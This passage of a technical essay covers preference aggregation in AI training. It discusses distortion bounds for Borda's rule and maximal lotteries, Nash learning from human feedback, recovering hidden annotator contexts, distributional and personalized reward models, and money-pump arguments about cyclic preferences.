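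The maximal lottery (the random choice that wins at least half the time, on average, against any option) has a distortion of exactly

R = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, this is about η/2. Borda's rule, which corresponds to ordinary reward fitting without a penalty for leaving the base model, has a distortion of at most R², or about η²/4. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations and comparison distributions for which its distortion is about η. The true worst case for Borda's rule is somewhere between these limits. Their formulas give the following values:

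| η | Chance of picking an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lottery | Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues use the error rate in the middle row as an illustration. They call the resulting guarantee of 2.34 for the maximal lottery "quite reasonable" for a worst case. None of these limits depends on the number of options.

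The proof for the maximal lottery is short. The logistic curve is steepest when two utilities are equal, with slope η/4. Its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1 is s = σ(η) − ½. It follows that a person's probability of preferring x to y is never more than

½ + (η/4) · u(x) − s · u(y)

Let x be an option drawn from the lottery and y the option with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half of these comparisons. Averaging the limit over people and over the lottery therefore gives

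(η/4) · (average utility of the lottery) ≥ s · (average utility of the best option)

So the best option is better by a factor of at most R = (η/4)/s. Borda's winner may lose to the best option in a direct comparison. We know only that it has the better record against the other options, so we have to use the inequality twice, which gives a bound of R².

No method can guarantee a factor below R if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a minority has utility 1 for option a and 0 for every other option, while the majority has utility 0 for a and a small positive utility for the others. With η = 4.6, for example, the minority could be about 19% of people and the small utility 0.1. Comparisons between any two options then split evenly, so they don't distinguish a from the rest. But a has an average utility of 0.187, against 0.081 for each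 of the others. If there are many options, a method will almost certainly choose one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.3. As the small utility approaches zero, this factor approaches R.

If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle find *a* by using the links between one person's answers. In that case, the lower limit applies only to methods that rarely choose an option that loses to every other by majority, such as Borda's rule and maximal lotteries.

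### What noisy judgements contribute

These guarantees depend on people making errors. Without errors, Borda's rule would have unbounded distortion. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer a to b, with utilities of 0.001 and 0, while the other 40% assign utility 0 to a and 1 to b. Without errors, a wins 60% of the comparisons, although b's average utility is more than 600 times higher. With errors at η = 4.6, the first group's choices are nearly coin flips, while the second group almost always picks b, so b wins 70% of the comparisons.

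The error rate therefore indicates how strongly people prefer one option. The college example changes in the same way once we divide its utilities by 20 to fit the scale from 0 to 1. High-income students prefer the answer without the grant by only 0.05, so with η = 4.6 they pick it 56% of the time. Low-income students pick the answer that mentions the grant 99% of the time. Overall, that answer wins with probability 0.55.

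More noise can even improve the result. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge responses A, B and C. The first group's utilities are 6, 1 and 4, and the second's are 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average. If all responses are equally common and each group follows a Bradley–Terry model, Borda's rule ranks A first, but it ranks B first if the noise doubles.

If the probability of choosing an option rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, we could calculate the exact difference in average utility from the comparisons. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences but flattens for large ones. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any curve that isn't a straight line, the comparisons may not show which option has the higher average. When η is small, every difference falls on the nearly straight part, and the distortion is close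 to 1.

The guarantees apply only if people make more errors when they care less. But a high-income student might find the grant information only slightly annoying and still reject it every time, because the annoyance is easy to notice. The guarantees also don't apply to the 60–30–10 example, because it has no errors within a context.

The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every utility in the population with the 19% minority would change the averages to 1.187 and 1.081. The loss in utility would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. A distortion of 2.3 is therefore alarming only if a utility of 0 means that a response has no value.

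### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a way to train a language model without fitting scores. It treats training as a game in which two versions of the model respond to the same prompt, and the version whose response people are more likely to prefer has the advantage. The method looks for a version that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other. For a single prompt with no penalty for moving away from the base model, this version is the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in practice, developers approach it by training the model against opponents generated from its own earlier versions.

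Real training also limits how far the model can move from the base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its guarantee of R relative to the best model within that limit. The same proof works because the best allowed model is one of the opponents that the trained model has to match.

Ordinary reward fitting has no such protection, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η. The following example, adapted from their proof, uses η = 10:

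| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for nearly everyone | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 1 person in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of beating c | 0.00035 | 0.00050 | |

Option c is the best, but the base model almost never produces it, and the limit keeps the trained model from producing it much more often. In practice, the choice is therefore between a and b. If c makes up 99.95% of the comparison distribution, the fitted scores depend mostly on how a and b do against c. Option b does slightly better against c because it has a few enthusiasts, so the trained model produces b almost every time. Yet a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons and has about 220 times b's average utility. A model trained with Nash learning would mostly produce a.

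This example needs a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the base model produces. Developers who collect comparisons of the base model's own responses don't have this mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward fitting can do in that case. They also show that the distortion of reward fitting has no upper limit if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

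They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its comparisons are not independent draws. The top model might therefore be much less useful on average than another, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Why average utility?

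All of this treats average utility as the right target. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural target for a single model that must serve everyone. A person's choices depend only on differences between utilities, so even unlimited comparisons from a known person determine their utilities only up to an added constant. A rule for combining people's utilities should therefore give the same ranking whatever constant we add to each person's utilities.

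Most rules fail this test. Suppose response A has a utility of 4 for one person and 1 for another, while response B has a utility of 2 for both. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person picks B. If we add 5 to the second person's utilities, A's become 4 and 6, B's become 2 and 7, and the same rule picks A. The average favours A by half a unit in both versions.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities pass. The constants must not affect how two responses compare, so the comparison can depend only on the difference between each person's utilities for them. These differences must also add up consistently from one response to the next, which leaves only weighted sums. Equal weights are the natural choice because unequal weights would count some people more than others. The theorem doesn't cover Borda's rule, because an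 option's Borda score also depends on people's utilities for the other options.

The argument assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the random errors sets the unit, so a person who answers more consistently counts as having stronger preferences. If people made no errors, we could also rescale anyone's utilities without changing their choices, and the average would fail the same test.

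Nor does the theorem show that fairness is unimportant. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Borda's rule ranks the medium summary first because it beats each of the others with probability 0.503. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but the medium summary is also the only one that gives every group some utility. Borda's choice is therefore right by a more egalitarian standard, such as the product of people's utilities, which, as Halpern and colleagues point out, favours this kind of broad approval.

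In the survey about electric cars, Borda's rule ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each political group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, had the highest average utility.

Anonymous comparisons don't determine which option has the higher average utility, even if people make errors. Suppose 10% of people prefer a to b by 4 units and 90% prefer b to a by 0.215 units, in a Bradley–Terry model with η = 1. The comparisons split evenly, and a is better on average by about 0.2 units. If we swap a and b, the comparisons still split evenly, but b is better on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of how people choose, no method can guarantee a better-than-chance ranking by average utility from such data. A developer who wants to maximise average utility therefore needs more information, such as which answers came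 from the same person.

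## Can the hidden contexts be recovered from the comparisons?

Suppose a thousand people each compare response a with response b once, and half choose a. Perhaps everyone finds the two about equally good and chooses more or less at random. Perhaps half firmly prefer a and the other half firmly prefer b. Or perhaps nobody has a view, and people chose only because the form didn't let them skip the question. A developer might want to treat the disagreement as noise in the first case, give different people different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these cases, however many the developer collects, but slightly richer questions often can.

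### What an anonymous choice leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much remains open. For a given pair, call a person's probability of preferring a minus their probability of preferring b their lean. It runs from −1 (always b) to 1 (always a). A person may also have no answer to give, because they are undecided, see a tie or refuse to compare. Three numbers then describe the population:

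- μ is the average lean.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean from person to person.
- α is the average probability of having no answer.

When the form forces a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person without an answer flips a fair coin. The share of choices for a is then (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α. An even split means only that μ is 0:

| Population | μ | τ | α |
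|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers evenly between a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal camps, each with a firm preference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has an answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Their theorem says that for a given μ, the data fit every combination of τ and α that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

and no others. Only a unanimous result settles both numbers. A result of 70 to 30, for instance, could come from a population where 40% firmly prefer a, nobody prefers b, and the other 60% would rather not answer. It could also come from two firm camps of 70% and 30%. No statistical test on anonymous choices can do better than a coin flip at telling two such populations apart.

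It is optimistic to assume that people without a view choose as if by a fair coin. If that 60% all picked the longer response, and b were longer, b would win 60 to 40 although nobody prefers it. We could then no longer recover even μ from the data.

### Asking the same person again

A second answer from the same person separates lasting disagreement from wavering. Someone with lean m who answers twice, independently, contradicts themselves with probability (1 − m²)/2. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Averaging the first expression over people and subtracting it from the second gives

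(disagreement between people) − (disagreement within a person) = τ/2

If 60% of choices favour a, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. If each person always makes the same choice, nobody contradicts themselves and τ is 0.96. If everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing a, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, and τ is 0. If people contradict themselves 30% of the time, τ is 0.36.

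In Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment with repeated gambles, 71 of 327 people switched their answer on one pair, compared with about 146 expected if the two answers had been independent. That makes τ about 0.46, out of a maximum of about 0.89, so roughly half of the possible persistent disagreement was present.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their lean. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will make the estimate of τ too large. A mood also counts as persistent disagreement if it lasts through both questions, and as wavering if it changes in between. τ also doesn't show why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues point out that the disagreement could reflect different values or merely different readings of the instructions.

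### Letting people decline to answer

Repeated answers don't reveal α, because a person who has no view and flips a coin each time looks the same as one who wavers. A "no answer" button solves this, because α is then the share of people who press it, and μ is the share who choose a minus the share who choose b. The button alone doesn't reveal τ, so a developer who wants all three numbers needs both the button and repeated questions.

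A single button records ties, refusals and cases where a person can't compare the options as the same response. Separating them would take more buttons. A developer could also record ties alone. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model so that training can use tie labels.

The number of answers needed depends on the accuracy required. Suppose a developer sets a threshold for τ and another for α, and the true values lie at least 0.1 from them. To be 95% sure of placing both values on the correct side of their thresholds for one pair of options, the guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 960 answers with the button, 15,300 repeated pairs of answers and 61,300 single answers. That guarantee is very conservative. The standard error from n repeated pairs is at most 1/√n, so if μ is already well known, 400 repeated pairs would usually be enough to estimate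 τ to within 0.1.

The tests used simulated answers, with 512 single answers per question and up to 64 of each other kind. Only the combination of all three kinds of answer reliably identified the right case. Since the simulations follow the assumptions of the proofs, they confirm the formulas but don't show how common each kind of disagreement is among real raters.

### Choosing the best of three

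We can also learn more by asking people to pick the best of three options. In the 60–30–10 example, two different sets of rankings produce the same pairwise table. In one, 30% of contexts rank b first, and in the other 40% do, so a choice among all three options tells them apart.

For three options, such choices and the pairwise table together determine every ranking's share. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, use the identity

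Pr(ranking a, b, c) = p(b,c) − Pr(b is the best of the three)

Option b is above c in three rankings, and it comes first in two of them. Subtracting the probability that b comes first from the probability that b beats c gives the probability of the remaining ranking (a, b, c). In the example, this is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for the first set and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for the second.

With four options this no longer works. There are 24 rankings, and because their shares sum to 1, 23 of the shares are unknown. Choices from every pair, every three and the full set of four supply at most 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 independent numbers. With four or more options, researchers therefore have to assume something about how utilities vary to recover the contexts.

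Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that the utilities in a random context follow a joint normal distribution, in which any two options can be correlated. They prove that pairwise comparisons never determine the correlations when there are three or more options. If all the averages are equal, every pairwise probability is one half whatever the correlations are. Choices among three options can still depend on the correlations. If a and b are near-copies whose utilities rise and fall together, and c varies independently with the same spread, people will pick c as the best of the three about half the time and a and b about a quarter each. If all three were independent, each would be picked a third of the time.

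Best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations in this model, apart from the unit of utility and any shift that affects every option alike. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also show that the number of sets of three a developer has to ask about grows roughly with the square of the number of options, while the number of possible sets grows with the cube. They report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

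In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) assume instead that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, that people differ in their weights, and that each choice has Bradley–Terry noise. If half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, each response in a pair is chosen half the time, however strong people's tastes are.

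Say the only feature is length, and short, medium and long responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2. Half the readers gain β units of utility per unit of length and the other half lose β.

| β | Share choosing the longer of any two | Share choosing the medium one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |

Readers with strong tastes in either direction avoid the medium response, and only the three-way choice reveals this. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by Fox and others, which shows that if infinitely many people each make one choice among three options, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem applies only if the features of the options vary enough, and the conclusion depends on the weighted-sum model being right.

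### Two comparisons from each person

Developers can also keep pairwise comparisons and record which choices came from the same person. Suppose half the readers in one population like long, formal answers and half like short, casual ones. In a second population, half like long, casual answers and half like short, formal ones. If length and formality matter equally, every comparison splits evenly in both populations. Two choices from each person, one about length and one about formality, reveal the difference. People who choose the longer answer also choose the more formal one in the first population and the more casual one in the second.

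Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that two comparisons per person are sufficient to determine the entire distribution of tastes when utility is a weighted sum of features and there are enough people. One comparison per person is sufficient if each person also says whether the preference is strong, meaning that the difference in utility exceeds a fixed threshold.

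One ordinary comparison per person determines only the average taste, but that is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the proofs that anonymous comparisons can't identify that option, because Ge and colleagues make an extra assumption. They treat each person's weights as a vector of length 1, so people can differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall. They also assume that the developer can produce two responses that differ in any chosen direction.

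Under these assumptions, the developer can recover the average taste with a simple method. The developer picks the directions at random and records each answer as an arrow of length 1 from the loser towards the winner. One person's arrows average to an arrow along that person's tastes, shortened by the same factor for everyone, so the average over the population is proportional to the average taste. In the college example, the low-income students care far more than the others, which the assumptions rule out.

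A developer who knows the full distribution of utilities can do more than maximise the average. Ge and colleagues consider subtracting a penalty for the spread of utilities across people, or choosing a small set of responses so that most people like at least one. Neither is possible with one ordinary comparison per person. Collecting two would require very little extra record-keeping, because a random code could link each person's answers, but Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep annotators' identifiers. Halpern and colleagues mention another easily collected signal, the time a person takes to answer, which can carry information about how strong the preference is.

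### Distributional preference learning

Most existing datasets contain only anonymous pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues look for traces of hidden context in these pairs using distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of possible utilities. The distribution should be wide if the response's value depends heavily on context.

In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), which describe a bell curve. It predicts that a beats b with probability

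Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The loss for one recorded comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. If a's mean is 1 unit above b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model gives a a 92% chance. Raising s(a) to 3 reduces this to 63%. Training therefore tends to widen the distribution of a response that loses surprisingly often to weak opponents and beats strong ones.

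The categorical version gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1. To predict how likely a is to beat b, it adds up the probabilities of those of the 100 possible pairs of utilities in which a's is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual result. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent a response that half the judges love and the other half hate.

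To measure how much context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow r² from regression:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

The first variance is across responses. An r² of 1 means that a response's utility never depends on context. With the true utilities of the 60–30–10 example, the options have means of 6, 2.8 and 2 and within-option variances of 24, 0.36 and 0. This gives an r² of 0.27, so hidden context would account for the other 73% of the variation.

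A model fitted only to comparisons may not recover this number. If a's best utility is 3.1 instead of 10, the comparisons stay the same but the true r² falls to 0.16. The fitted r² describes the fitted distributions, which depend partly on the shapes the model allows.

In the simulated test with options numbered from 0 to 1, the method correctly gave wide distributions to the options from 0.8 upwards, the only ones whose utility depended on the context.

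### Separate draws again

The formulas above draw utilities for a and b separately, whereas a hidden-context model uses one context for both. The learned distributions are therefore wrong when changes in context raise or lower both utilities together. In the earlier example, a's utility is always 0.01 above b's, so a wins every comparison. A model that had learned both distributions correctly would predict that a wins with probability 0.503. Fitting the data requires moving the two bell curves far apart or making them very narrow, and either change hides how much both utilities vary.

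A better training method wouldn't fix this. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that pairwise comparisons don't determine the correlations, so any method that uses only this data has to make an assumption about the correlations. Independence is the simplest assumption, but it's least plausible when contexts are people, since someone who likes one long answer will probably like another.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

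Comparisons don't fully determine the means and spreads, even if the draws are independent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for the mean-and-variance version in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

These two changes don't change r², because the shift doesn't affect any variance and the multiplier cancels. Responses also keep the same order if a developer ranks them by a low percentile of their distributions. But a spread of 2 has no meaning by itself, so a developer can't compare it with a spread of 2 from another model.

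Ties between means cause more trouble. When a and b have the same mean, the model predicts that a beats b with probability one half, whatever their spreads are. Standard deviations of 0.1 for a and 5 for b therefore fit the data as well as the reverse. With the same data, a cautious developer who prefers the narrower distribution would choose a in the first case and b in the second.

Fang and colleagues repair this with two extra questions about single responses: is this response better than a low standard t₁, and is it better than a higher standard t₂? Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the two shares of yeses. Then

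s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the standards are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low standard and 50% put it above the high one, its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. If the shares for a second response are 60% and 50%, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is about 4, so it divides opinion much more.

Existing datasets rarely contain such judgements, so Fang and colleagues produced the anchor labels with other reward models or with language models acting as judges. They report that their reward models outperformed those from competing methods on four datasets where raters often disagree, and that using them for training or for selecting responses also gave better results. However, the labels do not fully fit the theory, because the proof needs yes-or-no answers that vary as people's utilities vary. An external model that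 gives each response one fixed score produces one fixed label, which contains no information about how much people differ over that response. The gain may therefore come partly from the extra information about quality that the external model provides.

### The experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional preference learning on the HH-RLHF dataset, which has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, on the helpfulness labels alone, on the harmlessness labels alone, and on both combined without marking which was which.

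In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture had the lowest value in both versions, as expected if r² detects the hidden criterion. The absolute level means little, since r² on the same helpfulness data differs by 0.26 between the two versions. One reason for the difference may be that the categorical version was trained with a small bonus for spread-out distributions.

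The researchers then took 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched people's judgments about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
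|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank responses by the first percentile of their utility distributions, which is the utility a response exceeds in 99% of contexts. A helpful but harmful response scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its first percentile is low.

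The distributional models made fewer harmful choices than the standard model only when caution was applied. When they ranked responses by average score, both preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Caution reduced the categorical model's harmful choices from 60 to 25, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lowered its agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points. The cautious mean-and-variance model made 38 harmful choices, only nine fewer than the standard model, which may be chance. The researchers scored existing responses and didn't train a chatbot with any of these models, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour remained untested.

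Because the original prompts revealed the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a strong conflict that researchers have deliberately hidden, but not that the original dataset had a serious problem of this kind or that the method would find subtler contexts.

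The relabelling also introduced a second hidden context, namely whether a person or GPT-3.5 judged the pair. When both used the same criterion, they agreed on only 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The original researchers agreed with their own annotators about as often.

### Inferring a type for each user

If the data link each person's answers, a method can try to work out what kind of judge each person is. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a fixed number of types and train one language model for each. They use expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for finding groups that nobody has labelled, which alternates between two steps:

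- For each person, calculate the probability of each type, given that person's answers and the current models.
- Retrain each type's model on everyone's answers, weighted by those probabilities, and update the share of each type.

For example, suppose two types are equally common and, under the current models, the first picks the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time. If a person picks the shorter answer once, the probability that they belong to the first type is 73%. It rises to 84% if they pick it three times out of four, and to 97% if they pick it six times out of eight. With only one comparison per person, each person's type would stay uncertain, and by the earlier argument the types themselves would not be unique. For this reason, Chidambaram and colleagues designed the method to accept choices among three or more responses, and they report that such data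 gave better results than pairs.

Variational preference learning does not assume a fixed number of types. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a model to summarise a user's comparisons in a hidden variable. The reward model takes this variable as an extra input, so it can give the same response different scores for different users. On language datasets with diverse users, the method predicted preferences more accurately than a single reward model. In simulated control tasks, it recovered what each user wanted. It can also choose the next question to learn the most about the user.

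Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the rewards needed careful handling. This is a familiar difficulty, since a user's choices show which response they prefer but don't give a unit for comparing rewards between users.

Halpern and colleagues describe methods from 2025 that give each user a weighting over a few common scores. With five common scores, the method has to learn only five numbers for a new user, and a handful of comparisons may be enough to estimate them roughly. This assumes that a few shared dimensions explain most of the differences between people. Someone with unusual tastes would get the nearest available mixture of the common scores.

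Knowing the types also helps a developer who wants one model for everyone. Shirali and colleagues find that even a little information about annotators improves training. With feedback from every type of user, a developer can learn the model with the best average utility. But they prove that no loss like DPO's, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, can both learn that model and use the data efficiently.

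### Several scores without knowing who answered

Two further methods fit a collection of scores to anonymous comparisons. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* looks for a set of reward functions that each suit some group, without using group labels. It selects them by lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. This puts the comparisons in a random order, keeps the candidate functions that get the first one right, then keeps those that also get the second one right, and so on until one is left. Different orders favour functions that suit different groups. A function that compromises between groups tends to drop out early, because it gets some of each group's comparisons wrong.

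The paper reports that this method beat others in simple choice problems, a grid world, simulated robot tasks and the fine-tuning of language models. But we can't confirm from anonymous data that the specialists correspond to real people. In the population where some people like long, formal answers and others like short, casual ones, the anonymous votes would be explained equally well by one function that favors long, casual answers and another that favors short, formal ones.

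The method of pairwise calibrated rewards, proposed in 2025, is meant only to reproduce the disagreement. It fits a small collection of scores so that the share placing a above b matches p(a,b). Condorcet's cycle, which no single score can fit, takes three. For n options, n(n − 1)/2 + 1 suitably weighted rankings are always enough, because the linear ordering polytope has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. A system can then show users several responses, or pick one of the scores at random for each answer, so that minority views keep their share.

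Many collections of scores can match the same table. Ten scores could reproduce either of the two sets of rankings behind the 60–30–10 table. Both collections would be perfectly calibrated, but they imply different preferences for individual users. In the set that never puts *a* in second place, a user who prefers *a* to *b* must rank *a* first, and so certainly prefers *a* to *c* as well. In the other set, one of the six scores that put *a* above *b* ranks *c* first, so the probability that this user prefers *a* to *c* is 83%.

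## Should one choose the option that wins in most contexts?

Suppose option a pays $1 more than option b in 99 of 100 equally likely states of the world and $1,000 less in the other. If the context is the actual state, a beats b with probability 0.99. But a pays $9.01 less on average, and few people would choose it.

This objection to option a holds only if dollars lost in one state count against dollars gained in another. Other kinds of context, such as people or moral theories, may have no common unit like the dollar. So whether one should choose the option that wins in most contexts depends on what the contexts are.

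### States of the world

The advice to choose a fails when the choice is repeated. Someone who chooses option a 100 times, with a new state drawn each time, has a 63% chance of losing $1,000 at least once, and one such loss outweighs all the gains. So b wins in 63% of contexts if we compare the 100 choices as a package, although a wins in 99% if we compare them one at a time.

In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth described a paradox about choosing among random alternatives. W. H. Cherry retells it in *Apple Pie Paradox* as the story of a diner who rates three pies from 1 to 6. Each pie's quality varies independently of the others'.

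| Pie | Rating | Average | Chance of being the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | always 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Blueberry | 1 (51%) or 5 (49%) | 2.96 | 0.38 |
| Cherry | 2 (56%), 4 (22%) or 6 (22%) | 3.32 | 0.33 |

Apple pie beats blueberry with probability 0.51 and cherry with probability 0.56, so it is the Condorcet winner. Yet apple is the least likely of the three to be the best. Blueberry is the most likely, and cherry has the highest average. A diner who always orders the pie most likely to be the best will order blueberry from the full menu but switch to apple if the kitchen runs out of cherry.

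Choosing the probable winner also conflicts with a basic assumption of expected utility theory. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents the theory as one in which people have preferences over prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Two gambles with the same distribution are the same prospect, so the theory doesn't allow a preference between them. If X and Y from the earlier die example pay in dollars, they have the same distribution, but Y pays $1 more than X on five of the six possible rolls, so the rule favors Y.

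Someone who always chooses the option more likely to win would even pay 50 cents to swap X for Y, because Y would still beat X on five rolls out of six. But after the fee, Y is never more likely than X to pay at least a given amount, and for some amounts it is less likely.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they allow someone to take your money. Suppose three states are equally likely, and three bets pay as follows:

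| State | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | $1 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $2 | $1 | $3 |

Bet a beats bet b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. Someone who holds a and prefers whichever bet is more likely to win will swap a for c, swap c for b, and then pay 10 cents to swap b for a, which leaves them with the bet they started with and 10 cents less.

This version fails against a person who knows all three offers in advance. They can see that if they accept b, they will then pay to return to a, leaving them with a and 10 cents less. Because c beats that outcome, they accept the first swap, refuse the second and lose nothing.

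*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a different sequence that works even on people with foresight. The person starts with a and faces up to three choices:

1. Pay 10 cents to keep a and stop, or go on.
2. Swap a for b and stop, or go on.
3. Swap a for c, or keep a.

At the third choice, they would take c. The second is therefore a choice between b and c, and they would take b. The first is then a choice between paying 10 cents to keep a and ending up with b. They would pay, because a minus 10 cents still beats b in two states of three, even though they could have kept a for nothing. A longer sequence of choices can extract any amount of money from them, as long as their preferences stay the same when every option loses the same sum. A preference for the probable winner meets this condition, because it depends only on which bet pays more in each state.

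Earlier money pumps of this kind assumed that people would still expect to choose rationally later, after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) objects to that assumption. The three-choice sequence avoids it, because each choice that is rational according to the argument ends the sequence.

One reply is that the person could resolve at the start to refuse the first two offers and keep a at the end, and then stick to that plan. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit such a person, but argues that rationality doesn't require such resolve, because rationality applies to each action separately. At the third choice, the plan requires keeping a although the person would rather have c. The essay also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

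One could also reply by redescribing the outcomes. Having *a* minus 10 cents when one could have had *a* for nothing may be worse than simply having *a* minus 10 cents, and also worse than *b*. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that without limits on such redescription, no sequence of choices could count as irrational.

Borda's rule ranks any fixed menu without cycles, but this doesn't protect someone who reapplies it at each step to the options that remain. When two remain, Borda's rule is the same as majority rule, so the person still pays. They avoid paying only if they keep scoring every bet against all three original bets, including those no longer on offer.

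### Regret

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, offers a defence of comparing options state by state. Someone who chooses a feels regret if b would have paid more in the state that occurs, and is glad if b would have paid less. They prefer a to b if the average over states of

Q(u(a,z) − u(b,z))

is positive. Q is an increasing curve that treats gains and losses symmetrically, so that Q(−d) = −Q(d).

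If Q is a straight line, this is expected utility. If Q is +1 for every gain and −1 for every loss, it is the rule of choosing the probable winner. In regret theory, two gambles with the same distribution can differ in value, because the person also cares about what they would otherwise have received. Preferences can then form a cycle.

But the usual version of the theory doesn't support choosing the probable winner. Loomes and Sugden assumed that large differences count more than proportionally. Swapping X for Y in the die example gains 1 on five rolls and loses 5 on the sixth. If Q is linear, these balance. If large regrets count for more, the loss of 5 outweighs the five gains, and the person prefers X to Y. Their preferences among the six gambles still run in a circle, but in the opposite direction. They would also reject the option that risks losing $1,000 even more firmly than someone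 who maximises the average payoff.

*Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) takes a position between the two rules. It warns against relying on the probability of winning when the size of the difference matters, and suggests scaling the differences down to suit the situation.

### Criteria

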